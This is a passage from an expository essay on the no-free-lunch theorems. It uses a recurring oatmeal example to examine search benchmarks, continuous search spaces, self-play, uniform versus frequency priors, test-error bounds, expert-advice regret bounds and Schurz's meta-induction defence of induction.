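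Sroka then built two more benchmarks by adding and subtracting the original targets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average efficiency in each was about 0.33 lower than in the original, a statistically significant difference. This comparison pools all the orders, so it shows that the benchmarks differ, not that one order performs better than another.

The new scores are also doubtful. In one example, two of the original targets add up to a third, and Sroka reports that a certain order finds the 0 in three trials when this third target is "a sum" but in four when it stands alone. The target is the same in both cases, so the order must take four trials in both. The order takes one trial on one of the component targets and two on the other, which add up to three.

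Sroka also sampled targets from larger spaces. At the smallest of these sizes, the best order did over 18 per cent better than the worst on 16 or 17 "balanced" targets, which have about as many 0s as 1s. This gap is probably due to the small sample, because a class defined only by its number of 0s and 1s is closed under permutation, so no order is better across the whole class. The reported gaps were smaller, at 12 to 15 per cent, for another class that is not closed and so could show lasting differences. The exhaustive part of the study confirms the theorem, but the rest is weak evidence of violations.

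### Continuous candidates

The original theorem requires a finite number of candidates. Auger and Teytaud argued that search methods no longer tie when the candidates form a continuum, such as all cooking times between zero and one hour. *Free Lunch or No Free Lunch* (2012) cites their example of a simple bowl-shaped target in two dimensions, where an efficient method reaches the lowest point in four steps. But Rowe, Vose and Wright had already extended the theorem to sets of any size in 2009.

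Vose (2015), in *Continuous Lunches Are Not Free*, traces the conflict to Auger and Teytaud's requirement that targets be measurable. Roughly, this means that the proportion of candidates with values above any given level is well defined. Vose proves that every target in a closed set of measurable targets on the interval from 0 to 1 is constant except on a set of length zero. If a target is above some level on one part of the interval and at or below it on another, and both parts have positive length, a shuffle can move the high values onto a set so scattered that it has no definite length. The shuffled target is not measurable, so a set of measurable targets that contains the original target cannot be closed.

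Vose calls the measurability requirement artificial. In practice it excludes very little, because non-measurable targets do not turn up in engineering or science. The two results are compatible because they concern different sets of targets. So the tie fails in a continuum because of a very mild restriction on the targets.

Van Stein, Kononova and Bäck (2025), in *From Performance to Understanding*, still give continuous optimisation as a case where the theorems do not apply. They add that continuity alone has limited practical value, because the class of continuous functions is so broad that it gives little guidance about which method will do well. A computer also rounds every candidate to one of finitely many numbers, so the original theorem applies again. Continuity then amounts only to an expectation that neighbouring candidates have similar values.

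### Repeated trials and computing time

Wolpert and Macready count only the trials of new candidates. If repeated trials also count, a search algorithm that keeps no record and retries the same poor candidates does worse than one that keeps a record but otherwise follows the same plan. The algorithm with a record is never slower on any target, and this advantage doesn't depend on prior information about which targets are likely.

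Repeating a trial can also be useful. Wolpert and Macready, in a draft of *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, note that a method that sometimes returns to old candidates can outperform one that never does. Suppose the cook serves one bowl on each of three mornings and wants as many good ones as possible. If he tries 5, 10 and 15 once each, he serves as many good bowls as there are good times, an average of 1.5 over the eight targets. If he tries them in that order but repeats the first good time he finds on the remaining mornings, the average rises to 17/8, or about 2.1, and he does at least as well on every target.

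The cook relies on the target staying the same from one morning to the next. If the good times were redrawn at random each morning, he would gain nothing by staying with a good one. Repeated trials make a difference because they let him use methods that the theorem leaves out. *Free Lunch or No Free Lunch* attributes their effect to a failure of closure under permutation, but closure is a property of a set of targets, and the cook still faces all eight.

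Wolpert and Macready also leave out computing time. Two programs that try the same candidates in the same order get the same score, even if one takes a second to choose each candidate and the other takes a year. The faster program is better on every target.

Culberson, in *On the Futility of Blind Search*, claims that the no-free-lunch theorems limit what one can say for a search method much less than the standard conjectures about computing time do. According to those conjectures, no program can solve certain problems quickly in every case, even when given a full description of the case. Because that description already determines the target, a program that solves the case faster than its rivals does so through better computation rather than better information about which targets are likely.

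### Self-play

In self-play, computer players train against one another to produce a champion, which then meets an outside opponent. Wolpert and Macready score the champion by its worst payoff over the opponent's possible replies. They prove that some training methods outperform others under this score, averaged uniformly over all possible payoff functions.

In their smallest example, the player has two strategies, the opponent has two replies to each, and every payoff is either 1/2 or 1, which gives 16 possible payoff tables. Suppose the player has only two training games. Under one plan, the player tests both replies to the first strategy, keeps that strategy if both payoffs are 1, and otherwise switches to the second strategy without testing it. Under another, the player tests one reply to each strategy and keeps the strategy with the higher payoff, or the first if they tie.

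The first plan picks the best available champion on all 16 tables. The second plan fails to do so on one table, where both tested replies yield 1 but the untested reply to the first strategy yields only 1/2. The first plan therefore does at least as well on every table and better on average, scoring 23/32 against 22/32.

The search theorem doesn't apply to self-play because the champion's score depends on untested replies as well as the payoffs found in training. Such dependence doesn't always break the tie, since learners still tie under a homogeneous loss even though off-training-set error also depends on unseen outputs. In self-play, however, a strategy's score is its worst payoff against any reply, so a single reply can show that it is worse than a known alternative. A sensible plan then stops testing that strategy, which saves games whatever the payoff table.

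Wolpert and Macready argue that the theorem usually still applies to biological evolution, because evolution produces no champion to score against a later opponent. *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution* describes it as an open question which other forms of coevolution escape the theorem, and classifies them by the kind of solution each is meant to find.

### Which of these advantages need prior information

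Van Stein and colleagues write that an advantage is possible only when someone restricts the class of problems. They are right about problems with neighbours and about continuous targets, because both restrictions are claims about which targets occur. The cook has prior information if he knows enough about oats to expect similar cooking times to give similar bowls, but only an inductive bias if he assumes it.

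They also list coevolution among their examples, but the self-play result doesn't depend on restricting the payoff tables. All 16 tables count equally, and the better plan is better because of the rule for scoring champions. Similarly, the cook who keeps notes or stays with a good cooking time needs to know what a bowl costs, what counts as success and that the target is fixed. In everyday speech, this could be called prior information, but it doesn't favour any of the eight targets over the others.

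The argument's third premise, that a method differs from the baseline only by matching a non-uniform distribution of targets, is therefore false for search in general. It is true for methods that never repeat a trial, when the score depends only on the values found and computing time is not counted.

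## Whether a uniform average represents ignorance

The argument's second premise is that someone with no information should take the uniform average as her baseline, and so expect to be wrong half the time about unseen cases. But a prior describes more than her initial opinion. Together with the rules of probability, it also determines what she should conclude from any cases she might observe. A uniform prior over targets seems modest because it gives every target the same probability, yet it implies that the cases she observes should never change her expectations about unseen ones.

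### A prior that no data can change

Suppose there are $N$ possible inputs and two possible outputs, with each of the $2^N$ targets equally likely. Any results at $m$ different inputs leave $2^{N-m}$ targets, and exactly half of these give "tasty" at any particular unseen input. So

$$P(\text{tasty} \mid \text{data}) = \frac{2^{N-m-1}}{2^{N-m}} = \frac12,$$

whatever the data were. Seen and unseen cases are independent, like separate tosses of a fair coin. If the guest could try a million different kinds of bowl and every one was tasty, she would still have to give the next kind a probability of one half.

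In their 1995 study of Schaffer's conservation law, *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, Rao, Gordon and Spears describe the world of the uniform average as a "uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". All learners tie there because none can learn. They argue that a learner's gains on some problems are offset by losses on others only if the universe has certain symmetries, and that there is no reason to believe in advance that it does.

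One reply is that learners also tie under some non-uniform priors. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think this helps much, because those priors must also have a certain symmetry. The tie may still result only from choosing priors under which learning fails.

A coin shows how the uniform prior differs from ignorance. Suppose one person knows that the coin is fair and another has no idea how it is weighted. Both might give heads a probability of one half on the first toss, but after a hundred heads in a row only the second will expect another head. A guest who holds the uniform prior over targets is in the first person's position. She has a strong belief about the oatmeal before tasting any. Over 1,000 mornings, she must be more than 99 per cent sure that it will be tasty on between 45 and 55 per cent of them.

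Over an infinite series of mornings, the opinion becomes a certainty. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, in a passage cited by Sterkenburg and Grünwald, points out that the uniform prior gives probability 1 to sequences that no computer program could generate and in which the long-run share of tasty mornings is exactly half. He concludes that anyone who holds this prior is "a priori certain that the world is irregular".

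Sterkenburg and Grünwald reach a similar result for lists of rules. Suppose the inputs have forty yes-or-no features, and a researcher writes down 1,000 rules before seeing any data. She then picks the rule with the fewest errors on 10,000 examples. By a standard theorem, her expected risk is at most about 0.02 higher than that of the best rule on her list, whatever the target. But averaged uniformly over all targets, her expected risk is one half. So under a uniform prior, she must expect the best rule on any such list to do barely better than guessing, with an average risk of at least 0.48.

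### Two uniform priors over sequences

Carnap, in *On Inductive Logic* (1945), considered 101 individuals and one property that each might have. A complete description lists which individuals have the property, so there are $2^{101}$ descriptions. He gave them all the same probability and supposed that the first hundred individuals turned out to have the property. The two remaining descriptions differ only in whether the last individual has it, so the probability that it does is one half. It would also be one half if fifty of the hundred had the property, or none.

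Carnap granted that, before experience, there seems to be no reason to think one description less probable than another. He still rejected equal weights because they lead to what he called "the principle never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future".

He preferred to spread probability evenly over the number of individuals with the property, and then to divide each number's share evenly among the descriptions that have that number. Schurz (2020), in *Meta-Induction*, sets the two priors side by side for sequences of 0s and 1s. The sequence-uniform prior gives every sequence the same probability. The frequency-uniform prior gives every frequency of 1s the same probability. If 1 stands for a tasty morning and 0 for a bad one, then over three mornings they assign these probabilities:

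| Tasty mornings | Sequences with that number | Each sequence, sequence-uniform | Each sequence, frequency-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

After two tasty mornings, only 111 and 110 remain. They are equally likely under the sequence-uniform prior. Under the frequency-uniform prior, 111 is three times as likely as 110, so the probability of a third tasty morning is 3/4.

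After ten tasty mornings the gap is wider. Eleven mornings can contain anywhere from 0 to 11 tasty ones, so each number has a probability of 1/12. Only one sequence has eleven tasty mornings, so it gets the full 1/12. Eleven sequences have exactly ten and share 1/12 equally, so the one that ends in a bad morning gets 1/132. The odds of another tasty morning are therefore 11 to 1, a probability of 11/12. The sequence-uniform prior still gives 1/2.

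The same calculation works for any record. After $k$ tasty mornings out of $n$, the frequency-uniform prior gives the next one a probability of

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2},$$

which is known as Laplace's rule of succession.

The frequency-uniform prior lets the guest learn how often the oatmeal is tasty, but it commits her to the view that nothing else about the record matters, so it is not the true expression of ignorance. If good and bad mornings have strictly alternated for ten days, Laplace's rule gives the next morning a 6/12 probability of being good, despite the pattern. The prior can also mislead her. In the original oatmeal example, she has tried six of eight kinds of bowl, and only the two hot ones were tasty. If she gives equal weight to each possible number of tasty kinds, each of the two remaining bowls has a 3/8 probability of being tasty. She would therefore predict that both are bad,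 even though both are hot.

### The principle of indifference

Both priors come from the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give two hypotheses the same probability when they have no sufficient reason to think either more probable. The priors differ because they start from different lists of possibilities. The principle does not specify which list to use, and someone who has no information about oatmeal has no information for choosing one.

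Carnap thought the principle of indifference leads to contradictions and should be abandoned. Laplace's rule gives every property a probability of one half before any observations. But every bowl has exactly one of three properties: it is hot and sweet, hot but not sweet, or cold. Their probabilities should therefore add up to 1, but the rule makes them add up to 1.5.

Carnap's own formula avoids this by taking account of how specific a property is. He starts from a fixed vocabulary of basic properties. If there are $p$ of them, then there are $k = 2^p$ complete ways to describe an individual. A property that is compatible with $w$ of those descriptions has, after turning up in $s_1$ of $s$ individuals, a probability of

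$$\frac{s_1 + w}{s + k}$$

for the next one. If "tasty" is the only word in the vocabulary, then $k=2$ and $w=1$, and ten tasty bowls out of ten give 11/12 as before. But suppose the guest's language also has the word "salty", although she has no record of which bowls were salty. Then $k=4$ and $w=2$, and the same ten bowls give 12/14, or about 0.86. With ten basic words, the probability falls to 522/1034, barely above one half. She has eaten the same breakfasts in each case and has only acquired a larger vocabulary.

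Carnap wrote that only the consequences of his prior could justify it, and that nothing immediately recognisable in its definition could. He did not claim that ignorance required it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that philosophers and statisticians long ago stopped treating a uniform distribution as an objective expression of indifference. An evaluator who wants to spread probability evenly over a model's possible goals faces the same difficulty.

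### A defence from physics

Wolpert argues that experience supports equal weights on sequences over equal weights on frequencies. Statistical physics explains the behaviour of large bodies by treating all arrangements of their parts as equally likely, an assumption called the microcanonical ensemble. His example is the Ising model of a magnet, in which each of many tiny magnets, or spins, points up or down. If all arrangements of a very large number of spins are equally likely, the share pointing up is almost certain to be close to one half. He says a prior that treats all shares as equally likely would conflict with thousands of experiments. He also cites the maximum-entropy method, which starts from equal weights on arrangements and picks the most spread-out probability distribution that agrees with some known averages.

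Wolpert presents this as a criticism of Schurz, who he believes recommends the frequency-uniform prior. Schurz (2023), in *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, answers that he recommends no particular prior. He says that his defence of induction, meta-induction, works even under the sequence-uniform prior. He objects that the no-free-lunch theorem rests on that prior.

The physics gives premise 2 little support in any case. If thousands of experiments confirm that equal weights suit magnets and gases, physicists have excellent information about them. Someone who has no information about something else cannot learn what to expect of it from the physicists' success.

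The equal weights in physics also apply only to arrangements with a given energy, and that restriction can make learning possible. In a row of three spins whose energy is the number of neighbouring pairs that differ, only "all up" and "all down" have the lowest energy. These two are equally likely, yet anyone who sees the first spin can predict the other two with certainty. Similarly, the maximum-entropy method uses averages that someone already knows. If the guest knows only that 90 per cent of mornings are tasty on average, the method gives each morning a probability of 0.9, and all of the improvement over one half comes from the figure she supplied.

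### A commitment of one in a million

If the uniform prior amounts to a firm belief that nothing can be learned, one might expect that a person needs an equally firm belief in regularity to escape it. She does not. Suppose that the guest gives a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that every morning will be tasty, "always 1", and leaves the rest on the sequence-uniform prior. "Always 1" gives a run of $n$ ones a probability of 1, while the sequence-uniform prior gives it $2^{-n}$. After such a run, the odds in favour of "always 1" are therefore about

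$$10^{-6} \times 2^n.$$

Each tasty morning doubles the odds. The table shows them, along with the probability that the next morning is tasty under this mixture and under the frequency-uniform prior.

| Tasty mornings so far | Odds on "always 1" | Next is tasty, mixture | Next is tasty, frequency-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 1 to 977 | 0.501 | 0.917 |
| 20 | about even | 0.756 | 0.955 |
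| 30 | about 1,070 to 1 | 0.9995 | 0.969 |
| 40 | about 1.1 million to 1 | 0.9999995 | 0.976 |

For the first ten mornings, the guest is hard to tell apart from someone who holds the pure sequence-uniform prior. By the fortieth, she is far more confident than Laplace's rule would make her. A smaller initial weight on regular sequences only delays this. With a weight of one in a billion, the odds become even after about thirty tasty mornings instead of twenty. But if she gives all regular sequences together a weight of zero, no run of tasty mornings will raise it.

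So learning can require only a tiny prior commitment if there are enough data, but there may not be enough. For example, with only eight kinds of oatmeal, a rule that starts with a probability of one in a million still has odds of about 1 to 16,000 after matching six bowls.

The guest also still has a bias. She could give a weight of one in a million to other patterns too, such as "always 0" or strict alternation, but to no more than a million sequences in total, because her probabilities must add up to 1. There are about 1.1 trillion possible sequences of forty mornings, so fewer than one in a million of them can get that much weight, and the mixture alone doesn't justify her choice of which ones.

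### The burden of proof

Wolpert regards the uniform average as a tool and calls it a "category error" to read it as a belief. In his account, it does not matter whether the uniform prior works against induction. But if the average is not a belief, his theorems do not support premise 2, which is about what a person with no information should expect.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald find that Wolpert has not always been so cautious. In 1992 he wrote that a completely random universe could not be ruled out in advance, so a priori reasoning alone could not show how to generalise. In 1996 he went further and claimed that there are no a priori distinctions between learners. He also argued that the uniform distribution has a special status as "the average case", because averaging over all priors again makes learners equal. On his view, anyone who thinks their learner has an advantage in the real world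 must show it, since "the burden is on the user of a particular learning algorithm".

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the same doubt now applies to priors, because someone has to justify giving them all equal weight. A case with only two targets, A and B, shows that there is more than one way to do this. A prior is then a single number $p$, the probability of A. If all values of $p$ between 0 and 1 are equally likely, its average is 1/2 and neither target is favored. But one could equally well treat all values of $p^2$, the probability that two independent problems both have target A, as equally likely. The average of $p$ is then 2/3, and a learner suited to A does better. The principle of indifference therefore has the same problem when applied to priors as when applied to targets.

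Many of Wolpert's critics nevertheless accepted the burden he put on them. Rao, Gordon and Spears conjectured that our world has strong regularities, which further testing of physical theories might establish. Giraud-Carrier and Provost (2005) proposed, as a "weak assumption of machine learning", that learning problems do not come from a uniform distribution. Wolpert agrees with both points and thinks a non-uniform distribution is why some learners do better in practice, but he was asking for a formal justification for believing in a particular one.

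Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the critics should first have asked Wolpert to justify his own distribution and explain what the probability of a target means. If it is a degree of belief, someone has to defend the choice of a uniform distribution, which brings back the problems with the principle of indifference. If it is a physical chance, as some of Wolpert's earlier remarks suggest, some process in the universe must generate learning problems with definite probabilities. They see little reason to believe in such a process, let alone one that makes all targets equally likely.

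Much of this dispute disappears once we separate two claims a sceptic might make. The first is that the guest cannot prove, before she has any evidence, that her learner will beat chance on the unseen bowls. The sceptic needs no distribution to make this claim, because there is always some possible target on which she would fail. If she says she has a proof, she has to produce it. The second claim is that she should *expect* to do no better than chance. This is a positive claim about probabilities, so whoever makes it has to defend the prior behind it. Wolpert is right about who bears the burden of proof for the first claim, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald are right about who bears it for the second.

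### What remains of the second premise

Premise 2 is false if it means that ignorance obliges someone to adopt the uniform prior. A person with no information may decline to assign any probabilities to targets. Conventional learning theory doesn't require them either, since it assumes only that some unknown distribution produces the data. If the person does want a prior, ignorance does not determine which one to use.

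An expected error of one half can still serve as a baseline for comparing a learner with random guessing, because it does not depend on the uniform average. Someone who tosses a coin for each unseen bowl has this expected error on every target, and therefore under every prior over targets.

Without any assumption about the targets, no one is guaranteed to beat random guessing on unseen cases. This premise is weaker than the original argument's, and so is the conclusion it supports. Anyone who expects to do better than chance must have given some weight to regularities before seeing the data, but that weight can be as small as one part in a million, and it need not reflect knowledge, since they may have chosen those regularities without a good reason.

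## Advantages that need no prior over targets

The argument's third premise is that a method can differ from the baseline only by matching a non-uniform distribution of targets. This is false for search if we count repeated trials or computing time. For prediction, the possible counterexamples are squared error, memory for repeated cases, tests on new cases, and rules for combining the advice of several predictors. All four offer some advantage without a prior over targets, but only some of these advantages conflict with the premise.

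### Squared error and hedging

Suppose the guest writes 1 for "tasty" and 0 for "not tasty", may predict any number in between, and has a loss equal to the squared difference between her prediction and the truth. If she predicts 1/2 for an unseen bowl, her loss is 0.25 however it tastes. If she predicts 1, her loss is 0 on a tasty bowl and 1 on a bad one, so her uniform average loss is 0.5. The average is the same if she predicts 0. Squared error is not homogeneous, so Wolpert's theorem does not rule out this difference.

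On the uniform average, a prediction $q$ for an unseen bowl costs

$$\tfrac12(1-q)^2 + \tfrac12 q^2 = \tfrac14 + \left(q - \tfrac12\right)^2.$$

The average loss depends only on how far $q$ is from 1/2. A guest who predicts 0.9 for hot bowls and 0.1 for cold ones loses 0.41 per bowl on average, and so does a guest who swaps the two predictions. The advantage therefore comes from caution and has nothing to do with learning from the data. Wolpert (1995) similarly argues in a working paper that even under squared error, any learner does only as well on average as a "randomized" version of itself.

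Some of the benefit of hedging does not depend on the uniform average. On every target, a guest who tosses a coin and predicts 0 or 1 has an expected loss of 0.5, while a guest who always predicts 1/2 loses 0.25. More generally, the average squared loss of several predictions equals the squared loss of their mean plus their variance. If two guests predict 0.9 and 0.5, their mean prediction of 0.7 loses 0.09 on a tasty bowl and 0.49 on a bad one. The guests' losses average 0.13 and 0.53, which is 0.04 more in both cases. Anyone who has several predictions and no idea which is best should therefore average them instead of picking one at random.

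This is an exception to premise 3, but it helps only someone who can act on a prediction of 0.7. If the guest has to either eat what is in the bowl or leave it, she needs a yes or a no, and every way of choosing is wrong half the time when averaged uniformly over targets.

### Memory for repeated cases

Two guests predict which kinds of oatmeal are good, and they make the same predictions for kinds they have never tried. One remembers every bowl she has eaten, while the other tosses a coin even for kinds she has tried. The guest who remembers has the lower i.i.d. risk on every target. She has to assume that each kind always tastes the same, but she needs no view about which kinds are good.

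Her gain depends on the probability that the next bowl is of a kind she has already tried. Roos, Grünwald and colleagues call this probability the sample coverage in *Generalization to Unseen Cases* (2006). After four bowls chosen at random from eight kinds, the coverage averages about 41 per cent. Memory cuts her error rate on those repeats from one half to zero, so it lowers her risk by about 0.21.

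In larger problems the gain is usually much smaller. Roos and colleagues prove that a predictor's i.i.d. risk and its off-training-set error differ by at most the coverage, and show how to estimate the coverage from the training data. If a few inputs came up most of the time, a large sample would contain many repeats, so one with few repeats is evidence of low coverage, whatever the distribution.

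They applied this to standard data sets at 95 per cent confidence. For 4,177 abalone records with no repeats, the two kinds of error differ by at most 0.038. For a set of 32,562 records with 25 repeats, the limit is 0.096. The method fails when repeats are common. For 699 breast cancer records with 236 repeats, the limit is 1, the largest difference possible.

Memory is therefore a counterexample only if premise 3 is about i.i.d. risk. The original argument uses off-training-set error, which excludes test cases that also appeared in the training set.

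### Tests on fresh cases

Suppose the guest settles on a predictor and then tests it on $n$ new bowls, drawn independently from the same distribution as the bowls she will meet later. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits how far the observed error rate is likely to be from the predictor's i.i.d. risk:

$$P\big(|\text{observed error} - \text{risk}| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

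With $n = 1{,}000$, the right-hand side equals 0.05 when $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln 40 / 2000}$, or about 0.043. So if the predictor is wrong about 100 of 1,000 bowls, she can report a risk between 0.057 and 0.143. Intervals computed this way contain the true risk at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever the target.

The guarantee depends on how the cases arise. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain that learning theory allows any distribution, provided it stays the same over time and the draws are independent. They think this assumption is safe for handwritten digits collected from many people. It is not safe in drug discovery, where tests are expensive and researchers hand-pick the few compounds they test. The guest can make her draws independent by choosing bowls at random, which requires control over the sampling but no knowledge of which targets are likely.

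She also has to choose the predictor before the test. If she tries 1,000 predictors on the same 1,000 bowls and keeps the one with the fewest errors, a margin of about 0.073 covers all of them at once.

The guest gains an advantage from testing a predictor when she uses the result to make a choice. Suppose she has a rule and doesn't know whether to follow it or do the reverse. If the rule's risk is $r$, the reverse has a risk of $1-r$. She tests the rule on 1,000 bowls and keeps whichever version made fewer errors. She will almost certainly pick the better version if it is much better, and although she may pick the wrong one if the two are nearly equal, this raises her risk only slightly. By Hoeffding's inequality, her expected risk is never more than 0.02 above that of the better version, whatever the target.

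### What a test result means once it is known

Wolpert's theorems seem to contradict this. In his first 1996 paper on learning, he concludes that a low observed error does not show that the off-training-set error is probably low, even if the training set is large and the learner can produce only a limited range of rules. Roos and colleagues quote his stronger claim that, without prior assumptions, the observed error is "meaningless" as a guide to unseen cases. They reply that it can be a guide, because any bound on i.i.d. risk becomes a bound on off-training-set error once the sample coverage is added.

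To see how both can be right, suppose bowls have forty yes-or-no features, with all combinations equally likely. The predictor labels every bowl "tasty" and is wrong about 100 of 1,000 test bowls. Under the uniform prior, the expected error on the untested bowls is still one half, which is outside the interval from 0.057 to 0.143 around the observed error rate.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability over the samples that the guest might draw, with the target held fixed. On almost every possible target, about half of all bowls are tasty, so the predictor's risk is very close to one half. A test on such a target produces between 458 and 542 errors at least 95 per cent of the time, and the interval then contains the true risk. A result of only 100 errors has a probability below $10^{-138}$, and the interval would then miss the true risk.

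Wolpert instead holds the 100 errors fixed and considers all the targets that could have produced them. On nearly all of those targets, 100 errors was a fluke, because it would be a fluke on nearly all targets. The inequality's 95 per cent is an average over all possible error counts, so it can hold even if the interval is wrong every time the count is 100.

Wolpert calls guarantees that hold the target fixed "backwards", because the guest knows her data and does not know the target. He is right that after the test she cannot simply transfer the 95 per cent to her result, because a probability for the risk then requires a prior. But before the test she can say that her interval will probably contain the risk, and this is true under every prior, including the uniform one.

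As with the run of tasty mornings, a very weak prior is enough. A result of 100 errors in 1,000 is about $10^{160}$ times as probable if the predictor's risk is 0.1 than if it is 0.5. If the guest began with odds of one in a million on 0.1 against 0.5, she should now be practically certain that the risk is 0.1 rather than 0.5. Even this evidence cannot overcome the uniform prior, which gives all targets with a risk of 0.1 or less a combined weight below $2^{-500{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. The observed error is therefore meaningless to someone who holds that prior, but a person can be ignorant of the target without holding it.

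### Prediction with expert advice

A test on fresh cases requires independent draws, but prediction with expert advice doesn't. Each morning for $T$ mornings, the guest hears the predictions of $N$ experts and then predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty. An expert can be a person or any rule, such as "always tasty" or "the same as yesterday". The guest's regret is the number of errors she makes minus the number made by the best expert, which she can identify only afterwards.

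Wolpert illustrates the idea with a simple method: follow whichever expert has the best record so far. This works well if one expert is clearly ahead, but it can also fail badly. Suppose the experts are "always tasty" and "always bad", the guest follows "always tasty" when they are tied, and the mornings alternate between bad and tasty, starting with bad. She first predicts "tasty" and is wrong. "Always bad" now has the better record, so she predicts "bad" the next morning and is wrong again. The experts are then tied again, and the cycle repeats. Over 1,000 mornings she makes 1,000 errors, while each expert makes 500.

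She can avoid this by spreading her trust. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. Each morning she picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and makes the same prediction. Afterwards she multiplies the weight of every expert that was wrong, whether or not she followed it, by $e^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. With a suitable $\eta$, her expected regret on any sequence is at most

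$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\ln N}.$$

The proof follows the total weight of the experts. Let $p_t$ be the share of the weight that belongs to experts who are wrong on morning $t$, which is also the probability that the guest is wrong. That morning multiplies the total weight by $1 - p_t + p_t e^{-\eta}$. By a lemma of Hoeffding's, this factor is at most $e^{-\eta p_t + \eta^2/8}$. The total starts at $N$, so if $E$ is the sum of the $p_t$, her expected number of errors, the final total is at most

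$$N e^{-\eta E + \eta^2 T/8}.$$

The final total is also at least the weight of the best expert, which is $e^{-\eta L}$ if that expert made $L$ errors. Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives

$$E - L \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, and it then equals the bound above.

For 1,000 mornings and ten experts, $\eta$ is about 0.136, so each error reduces an expert's weight by about 13 per cent. The bound on the guest's expected errors beyond those of the best expert is about 34, or 0.034 per morning. If the best expert makes 100 errors, the guest should expect at most about 134, even though she did not know at the start which expert would be best. Over 100,000 mornings the bound rises to about 339 errors, but falls to 0.0034 per morning.

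The bound holds even if a cook knows her method and chooses each morning's oatmeal to defeat it, as long as he can't see her random choice of expert before he cooks.

None of this changes the uniform average. Wolpert shows that one can treat the guest's task as a supervised learning problem with the mornings as inputs, so every way of using the experts has an average error of one half. Over all possible sequences of 1,000 mornings, the guest and each expert average 500 errors. But if the ten experts' predictions are independent, the best expert on each sequence makes about 476 errors on average, purely by luck. The guest's average regret is then about 24, which is within the bound of 34 even though she does no better than chance.

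### Large wins and small losses

Suppose one of the ten experts predicts by tossing a coin. Its expected number of errors is 500 on every sequence, so the guest's is never more than 534. On a sequence that one of the other experts predicts perfectly, her expected number is at most 34. The table compares her method with tossing a coin and with a method that always predicts the opposite of hers.

| Sequence of 1,000 mornings | Weighted experts | Opposite method | Coin |
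|---|---|---|---|
| One expert is always right | at most 34 | at least 966 | 500 |
| The worst sequence for the weighted experts | at most 534 | at least 466 | 500 |
| Average over all sequences | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The weighted method can make over 930 fewer errors than its opposite, and it never makes more than 68 extra. Their averages are still equal because the method's small losses are numerous enough to offset its large wins. For each sequence on which the guest makes 466 fewer errors than the coin, there must be at least 14 on which she does slightly worse than it.

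These are head-to-head minimax distinctions, like the one between the two cooks who tied on average, although only the first ever won by two bowls. Wolpert explains that such distinctions are possible because the theorems describe each learner's errors separately and do not compare two learners' errors target by target.

The same thing happens when someone chooses a rule by its record on training data. If a researcher picks, from a list of 1,000 rules, the one with the fewest errors on 10,000 examples, its expected risk is at most 0.019 above that of the best rule on the list. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove a matching bound for the rule with the most errors, whose expected risk is at most 0.019 below that of the worst rule.

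Picking the rule with the most errors can beat picking the rule with the fewest only if the best and worst rules have risks within about 0.037 of each other, and it can win by no more than that. If the list contains a perfect rule and its reverse, picking the rule with the fewest errors wins by at least 0.96. The same asymmetry holds between cross-validation and anti-cross-validation when there is enough data to compare the candidates. Wolpert noted in 1995 that cross-validation may have better minimax properties, and in 2020 he speculated that head-to-head distinctions might eventually explain why people should use it.

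If the guest holds the uniform prior and wants the lowest expected error, she has no reason to prefer either method. If she wants to limit her errors in the worst case, she should toss a coin, because a coin never has more than 500 expected errors. The weighted method is attractive if she would regret ignoring an expert who turned out to be right.

It is also attractive if she gives a modest probability to one of the experts being good. Let $p$ be her probability that some expert is always right. Then she expects at most 34 errors with probability $p$ and at most 534 otherwise, which is at most

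$$34p + 534(1-p) = 534 - 500p.$$

This is below 500 whenever $p$ is above 6.8 per cent. She doesn't need to know which expert it is, and the rest of her prior can be anything. But if she puts no weight on any expert being better than chance, the bound gives her no reason to expect an advantage.

### Meta-induction and Hume's problem

Schurz uses results of this kind to defend induction. Meta-induction applies induction to methods, combining the predictions of other methods according to their past success. In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), he argues that meta-induction is optimal in every possible world, because in the long run it does about as well as the best method available. The proof does not assume that nature is uniform, so it avoids the circularity Hume identified. Since inductive methods have so far predicted better than their rivals, meta-induction now favours them, and Schurz concludes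 that people are justified in using them.

Wolpert calls this reasoning "subtle and rich but ultimately flawed". He objects, among other things, that scientists compare only a few theories at a time and do not revise their choice after every new observation. He concludes that the guarantees are weak when applied to actual science. Someone who rarely updates the weights is indeed not following the method in the proof. But comparing fewer theories makes the regret bound smaller, although a short list is less likely to contain a good theory.

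His main objection is that the gains are only head-to-head distinctions, and that under some priors the opposite method succeeds. He shows this by using cross-validation to choose between two rules, one that predicts the more common output in the training data and one that predicts the less common output. If every bowl is tasty, or every bowl is bad, cross-validation picks the "more common" rule and is always right, while anti-cross-validation picks the other rule and is always wrong. By the no-free-lunch theorem, anti-cross-validation must do better than chance under some other prior. Because the two methods always make opposite predictions here, apart from ties, cross-validation does worse than chance under that prior.

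A prior that favors anti-cross-validation over cross-validation is easy to construct. Suppose breakfast is either tasty on the first ten mornings and bad on all later ones, or the reverse, with equal probability. A guest who uses cross-validation on the first ten mornings to choose a fixed rule will be wrong on all later mornings, whereas anti-cross-validation would have given her a rule that is right on all of them.

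This example works against someone who stops learning after ten mornings, but not against meta-induction. Suppose the guest keeps updating her weights on "always tasty" and "always bad" for 1,000 mornings. If the oatmeal turns bad after the tenth, "always bad" makes ten errors. The bound for two experts adds about 19 to the better expert's errors, so she can expect at most about 29. A sequence can keep her near 500 errors only if both experts also do badly.

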